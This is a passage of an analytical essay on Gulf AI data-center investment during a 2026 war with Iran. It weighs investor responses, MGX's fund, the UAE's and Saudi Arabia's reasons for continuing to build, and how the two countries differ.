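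Government credit ratings are a poor measure of the risk to data center investors. Moody's lowered its outlook for Bahrain during the war, a warning that it may cut the country's rating, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Bahrain already had much weaker public finances than the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so the change reveals little about either of them. Ratings also measure whether a government will repay its debts, which it could easily do after losing a data center. The interest rate on a loan for a single data center would be a better measure, but lenders seldom publish it.

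The war could still reduce what the states can afford. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink the UAE's economy by about 5% and Saudi Arabia's by about 3%. Kuwait and Qatar could each lose as much as 14%.

### What investors have done

Local investors are undeterred by the war, according to Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors. Pichelli told Fattah and colleagues that some foreign investors were continuing almost as intensely as before, while others preferred to wait. Pichelli advises data center operators in the region and is close to the deals, but also benefits when they go ahead, which makes the admission that some investors are waiting more convincing.

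One large private equity group told the same reporters that it expected demand to keep growing and was looking for Gulf data centers to buy now and sell later at a higher price. This is a bet on the region's recovery, but buying an existing data center adds no capacity unless the seller uses the money to build another.

Deals that were nearly complete before the war have done best. In March, a banker told Infralogic that most banks were focused on finishing such deals and that pricing new ones could be very difficult. Infralogic listed Masdar's solar and battery plant among the projects close to completing their financing, and the banks went ahead with their loans in July. This is good evidence that foreign banks will still lend for infrastructure in Abu Dhabi. It is weaker evidence that they will lend for AI projects, because a state company buys the emirate's electricity and the plant could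 serve other customers if the campus never filled up.

Infralogic reports that construction at the Al Dhafra gas plant also resumed, with additional security, two days after an Iranian missile attack on the nearby air base. The Canadian investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead, according to CSIS.

In May, EnterpriseAM valued planned data centers at $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, and reported that the projects in both countries were still moving forward. The UAE figure can cover only part of the 5 GW campus, which would cost at least $150 billion including chips. Planned projects stay in such totals until someone cancels them, so the totals are a poor measure of new investment.

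Reports of investors pulling out are less common, but companies that decide to wait have no reason to announce it. Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom* describes a freeze on Gulf data center projects because of the war. This is weak evidence because the site relays another outlet's report, but the reported freeze fits Pichelli's account of a split. Humain's continued reliance on state money may be another sign of that split.

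### MGX's $49 billion

During the war, MGX, which finances the Abu Dhabi campus, closed its fund at $49 billion, above its target of $45 billion. It announced the close on 1 July (金融界, *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资*, 2026). The investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors for such a fund (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026).

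The fund shows that foreign investors trust MGX to choose AI investments, but not that they want to own data centers within range of Iranian missiles, because MGX invests much of its money abroad. In the first half of 2026, MGX co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI, and joined other rounds for Anthropic and xAI, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). It is also building a large AI campus in France with Nvidia. A pension fund that invests in MGX could profit from these investments even if the UAE built no more data centers.

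Some of the money may return to the Gulf. OpenAI is due to operate part of the Abu Dhabi campus, so it could spend some of what it raises from MGX on computing there. Fattah and colleagues argue that Gulf funding makes it harder for AI companies to break ties with the region. But a company can keep an investor happy with a fairly small local project, and MGX's stake in OpenAI does not oblige OpenAI to rent a gigawatt of capacity.

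A larger figure, reported in September by the emirate of Abu Dhabi's financial center, Abu Dhabi Global Market, has the same problem. The center reported more than $100 billion of AI-focused capital. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) found that the announcement described the money as "deployed" in one place and "held" in another, and that about half of it was MGX's fund. Even the money already spent may have been invested outside the UAE, since a fund registered in Abu Dhabi can buy shares in California companies.

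MGX could not pay for the whole campus by itself. 金融界 reports that it plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. Even if it spent all of that on Stargate UAE and nothing on OpenAI, Anthropic or France, it would need three to four years to pay for the first gigawatt and at least 15 years for all five.

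## Why the governments carry on

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has published a full case for continuing to build during the war, but their officials, and analysts who talk to them, have given four main reasons: AI can replace some of the income from oil and gas, American investment gives Washington a reason to defend the Gulf, stopping would reward Iran, and the two states have already spent too much to turn back. These reasons justify different amounts of building, and some may justify finishing the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi without justifying another 4 GW.

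### Replacing the income from oil and gas

This argument predates the war. In BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Khazna's chief executive compared the UAE's plan to become an AI hub with the rise of Emirates, the Dubai airline. The comparison works for geography but not for jobs. Emirates' parent group employs more than 100,000 people, while a data center needs many workers to build it but few to run it. At one permanent employee per megawatt, which is probably generous, the full 5 GW would employ 5,000 people, about as many as were working on just the first two buildings in December 2025.

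The income would be more useful than the jobs. If the UAE owned the buildings and sold the electricity, while tenants owned the chips, the full 5 GW campus would bring in $8.6 billion a year before costs. The buildings would cost about $50 billion at the Saudi construction price, and a yearly rent of 12% of that would be $6 billion. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $2.6 billion. The total equals the value of about 330,000 barrels of oil a day at the pre-war price of $72, or roughly a tenth of the more than 3 million barrels a day the UAE produced before the war. The state could earn several times more by owning the chips, but it would have to spend at least $100 billion on them and replace them every few years.

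A bigger gain could come from using AI in the rest of the economy. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites an estimate by the head of the International Monetary Fund that AI could raise the Gulf states' non-oil output by up to 2.8%. The oil company Saudi Aramco put its own gains from AI at $1.8 billion in 2024. But those gains come mostly from making oil cheaper to produce, which doesn't replace oil as a source of income. Also, a company in Riyadh can use AI that runs on servers in Europe, so most of these benefits don't depend on having data centers at home. Some sensitive data must stay in the country, but storing and processing it would take far less than 5 GW.

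It is also unclear how much expertise the Gulf would gain. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that the Gulf funds' earlier stakes in Silicon Valley brought little technology home. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, described the region in DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) as mainly a consumer of models developed elsewhere. Local companies would learn more from running large data centers than from owning shares, but they would not learn how to build leading AI models that way.

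The war showed how easily Iran could block oil exports, which Alexander thinks strengthens the governments' case for diversification. But a second source of income helps in a crisis only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first, and Iran has stopped both oil tankers and Amazon's servers. AI therefore gives the Gulf states little protection against Iran, though it could protect them against a long decline in demand for oil.

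The UAE can still afford to build. Before the war, the IMF expected it to run budget surpluses totaling $158 billion over five years, about the cost of the whole campus including chips. In March, Alexander estimated that the UAE might still have a surplus in 2026. Saudi Arabia was already heading for a deficit of about 6% of its economic output, and Alexander expected the war to add little to it because the kingdom can export most of its oil through the Red Sea. Alexander made these estimates in the first weeks of the war, which has now lasted nine months. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion, so neither government is likely to run out of money. But AI now competes for funding with repairs, air defense and new export routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz.

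### American protection

Five days before the war began, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026). He argued that if the Gulf became essential to America's competition with China, Washington would defend it without needing a treaty. His precedent was Al Udeid, an air base that Qatar built in the 1990s to attract American forces. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a prewar paper by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that AI computing would tie the United States to the Gulf as oil had. It also warned that Iran could attack the data centers.

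Iran attacked all six Gulf monarchies within hours of the war's start, although Cook had expected that no rival would "mess with" these countries. That expectation was already doubtful, because Iran had fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 and Israel had bombed Qatar's capital that September. In 2019 a drone attack disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, and Washington blamed Iran but did not retaliate militarily. If an attack on that much oil production did not bring an American military response, data centers may not guarantee one either.

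American forces helped once Iran began firing. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) counts 7,409 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones up to 6 May, of which 403 hit something. *The Middle East Power Paradox* (Stroul, 2026) reports that the United States alone intercepted 1,700 missiles and drones before the April ceasefire. It is uncertain whether both counts cover roughly the same attacks, but if they do, there could have been up to five times as many hits without the American interceptions.

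However, nobody has shown that the Gulf states received any of this help because of their AI investment. The United States has troops and bases in the Gulf and would have defended them anyway. Its help also has limits. Stroul writes in *The Middle East Power Paradox* that Iran's strategy of attrition "badly strained the U.S. arsenal". *Calculated Restraint* (2026), from the NESA Center, a US Defense Department institute, reports that the Gulf states worry about attacks too large to stop and about Washington abandoning them, as they believe it abandoned Afghanistan in 2021.

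In a CSIS article published after the March strikes, Joseph Farsakh questioned whether siding with the United States was "the cause of the threat, rather than the cure for it". He notes that the UAE went furthest, establishing relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords and working closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and Iran attacked them less fiercely.

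That pattern fits Farsakh's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the UAE is also close to Iran and full of valuable targets. Keeping some distance did not spare the other states. Qatar and Kuwait suffer the largest economic losses in the Goldman Sachs projection that Farsakh cites, and *Middle East war* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking Kuwait and Bahrain in November. All of these countries host American forces, which probably explains more of the danger than their AI deals do.

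The data centers themselves are a more direct test of whether American ownership protects a site. Iran attacked Amazon's in both March and July, though such protection should have made them among the safest in the Gulf. The US attack on an Iranian data center did not restore Amazon's service. The Gulf states' investments also gave them little say over the war, which Alexander writes they had "strenuously advised against".

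So far the partnership with the United States has brought the UAE more technology than safety. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes American officials who link the July 2026 easing of chip exports to the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner".

Even so, breaking with Washington now could leave the Gulf states worse off, because they might lose American interceptors while Iran kept its missiles. During the war, Cook argued in *Gulf Leaders Didn't Want the Iran War* that the region's leaders had not necessarily wanted the war but now needed Trump to remove the threat. Farsakh expects the Gulf states to seek more independence without a dramatic break, and doubts that they will redirect their technology investments. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why the Gulf states won't side with America* also predicts that they will hedge more among the great powers. American Security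 Project, another Washington think tank, argues that the war confirmed the Gulf's doubts about relying on the United States.

### Refusing to reward Iran

Halting a multibillion-dollar project because of Iran's attacks would give Iran a reason to carry out more of them and show investors that a few drones can end a Gulf government's plans. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argued in May that the strikes were meant to scare off investors and had failed. The money comes largely from states that plan over decades, and Gulf officials told him that they would not slow down. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said that month that his country was "all in on American tech".

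This is good evidence that Iran did not deter the governments, but weaker evidence that it did not deter their customers. Soliman acknowledged that the American companies had mostly stayed silent and that some were waiting to see what happened. Soliman also noted that the Gulf states supply the capital in many of these deals, which reduces the companies' risk. The confidence these companies show therefore depends partly on the governments' money.

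Soliman compares the Gulf with Taiwan, South Korea and Ukraine, which built up important industries under threat. The comparisons are only partly convincing. China has threatened Taiwan's chip factories but never bombed them. South Korea pursued its industrial drive of the 1970s partly to make its own weapons, and Ukraine's defense companies sell to a country at war, so an attack can increase demand. An attack on a data center is more likely to drive its customers away, and Amazon told its Gulf customers to leave.

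The Gulf governments' determination has not visibly deterred Iran. They promised throughout the spring to continue the projects, and in July the IRGC attacked Amazon in Bahrain again. Their persistence could still discourage attacks over several years if Iran concludes that the attacks achieve nothing. But it also gives Iran more valuable targets as the data centers fill with chips.

The argument about reputation has a similar problem, because cancelling the Abu Dhabi campus would embarrass the UAE, but losing a full data center there could embarrass it more. The government can reduce both risks by finishing the buildings under construction and moving the rest of the project elsewhere, as Reuters' sources expect. Iran would then have changed the project without stopping it. Dispersal would also be consistent with Soliman's recommendation in May that the Gulf avoid putting gigawatts of capacity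 in one place.

### Money already spent

Sebastian Sons of CARPO, a German think tank, told DW that the UAE had invested so much in its AI strategy that "turning around won’t be an option". MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* puts the UAE's AI investments at home and abroad at $148 billion since the start of 2024. But money that a government cannot recover is no reason to continue, because it is gone either way. Much of the $148 billion also isn't at stake, since the UAE would keep any shares it has bought in foreign AI companies even if it never built another data center.

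Whether to finish a project depends on how much more it will cost and what it will be worth when finished. By the earlier estimates, a working 200 MW data center in Abu Dhabi costs $7.6 billion, of which Khazna's two finished buildings account for about $2 billion. If the war has reduced the value of a working data center to $7 billion, starting one from scratch would lose money, but finishing this one would cost another $5.6 billion and leave the owners $1.4 billion better off than stopping. If the value had fallen to $5 billion, they should stop, however much they had already spent.

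Having half-built assets is therefore a good reason to finish the first 200 MW and probably some of the rest of the first gigawatt, but it does little to justify building the other four gigawatts, for which there are few signs of construction.

Contracts can also make stopping expensive. TechRound argues that the Gulf states could not stop because they had signed contracts, secured chips and laid foundations. A supplier could charge a cancellation fee, and EWEC is committed to buying the Al Dhafra gas plant's output. But EWEC could sell that power to other customers, and the deals TechRound lists include $23 billion in "strategic technology partnerships" for Humain, which may be much easier to leave than purchase contracts. And because the UAE promised to match its own data centers with investment in American ones, building less at home would reduce the amount it has to invest in the United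 States.

Sons may have meant something broader than money, since he also said that the UAE wants to become an irreplaceable player in AI. That ambition is a reason to continue, but it has to be justified by the future benefits of AI, not by past spending. Cancelling is also possible. DW reports that a planned $1 billion data center in Kenya, which G42 had announced with Microsoft in 2024, was called off in May, though the war may have had nothing to do with it.

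### Views before and after the July strikes

Most of these arguments date from before the IRGC's attack on Amazon on 21 July. Cook was the first to change position. By 10 April, less than seven weeks after describing AI as insurance, Cook (2026) was writing in *Where Do the Gulf States Go From Here?* that an American war had "shattered" the Gulf's economic model. Soliman repeated the case for continuing in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* on 16 July, after the ceasefire had collapsed but five days before the attack on Amazon.

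In that article, Soliman argued that the Gulf should copy Ukraine's response to Russian threats to its digital infrastructure. Ukraine kept government services running partly by moving data to servers abroad. Moving data abroad is a good way to protect a country's records, but it doesn't justify building gigawatts of computing capacity within range of enemy attack.

Alexander, Sons and Farsakh do not appear to have published revised views since July. But Alexander and Sons attached conditions to their optimism that now look harder to meet. Alexander warned in April that investors could lose confidence for a long time if the United States or Israel seemed likely to keep returning to bomb Iran. Sons told DW in June that lasting damage would require a long conflict and a failure by the UAE to adapt. The fighting has since resumed twice. New Lines Magazine's *The Paths Forward for the Gulf States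 and Iran*, written in July, expected the Gulf states to manage the conflict with Iran rather than resolve it. In November a senior Emirati official was hoping for a breakthrough but "braced for the worst", according to Arab News' *UAE says hoping for breakthrough yet ‘braced for the worst’* (2026).

Two later articles still favor building. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* appeared the day after the July attack and presented AI as a new foundation for relations with Washington. Its list of risks includes electricity, water and a shortage of skilled staff, but not missiles. *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) is more useful because it takes the attacks into account. Elizabeth Dent, a former Pentagon official now at the Washington Institute, wrote in September that Saudi Arabia was "leaning in anyway", although the threat "may get worse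 before it gets better". She also rejected the idea that American security guarantees had "entirely collapsed".

### How the two countries differ

In the spring, Saudi Arabia looked much safer than the UAE. It had suffered fewer attacks, and Alexander considered Oxagon, on the Red Sea, the best place in the kingdom to avoid attacks from Iran or Yemen. That advantage has shrunk. Yemen's Houthis had attacked Saudi Arabia by October, and on 6 December Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues (2026) reported in *Middle East War* that the Houthis had targeted Riyadh. Humain's Riyadh sites and its planned campus at Al-Saad are in that part of the country. Oxagon is farther from Yemen than Riyadh is, but Houthi missiles have reached Israel, which is farther still.

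The UAE has stronger finances than Saudi Arabia, so it can pay for protection, wait for tenants and accept a low return for years. Saudi Arabia's Humain is looking for outside investors, who can refuse to take the risk. Tom's Hardware expects the most important state-backed projects in the region to continue, while smaller ones that depend on outside debt become harder to justify. Humain has projects of both kinds.

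The UAE also depends more on a single project. It plans to build all 5 GW on one campus, which it named after its partnership with the United States and unveiled with Trump, so any retreat would be obvious. Humain has several sites and builds them in small stages, so it can delay one without announcing a change of plan. Humain would lose some of that flexibility if it built all 6 GW at Al-Saad.

The two governments also want somewhat different things from AI. The UAE, which has roughly a million citizens, wants to sell computing to the world. The $8.6 billion a year from renting out a 5 GW campus would be about $8,600 for each Emirati. Saudi Arabia has nearly 20 million citizens, so the same income would be only about $430 for each of them. The Saudi case for AI therefore depends more on making the rest of the economy productive, which Dent describes as a central aim of the kingdom's Vision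 2030 plan.

Saudi Arabia is also spreading its partnerships more widely than the UAE. In one week around the beginning of September, Humain announced plans with the American companies AMD and Cisco for 1 GW of AI infrastructure by 2030, and with Together AI for a 250 MW data center. At about the same time, other Saudi companies signed deals with Chinese firms including Tencent, and Humain released an Arabic model built on Chinese technology. In early December the kingdom signed a defense pact with Qatar, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026). The UAE has tied itself more closely to Washington, so it would lose more if American protection or chip supplies became less reliable.

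Rivalry gives both governments another reason to continue. Dent says the two countries are competing to become the region's main AI hub, and that Abu Dhabi is still ahead. If either paused, American companies that wanted to stay in the Gulf could take their next project to the other.
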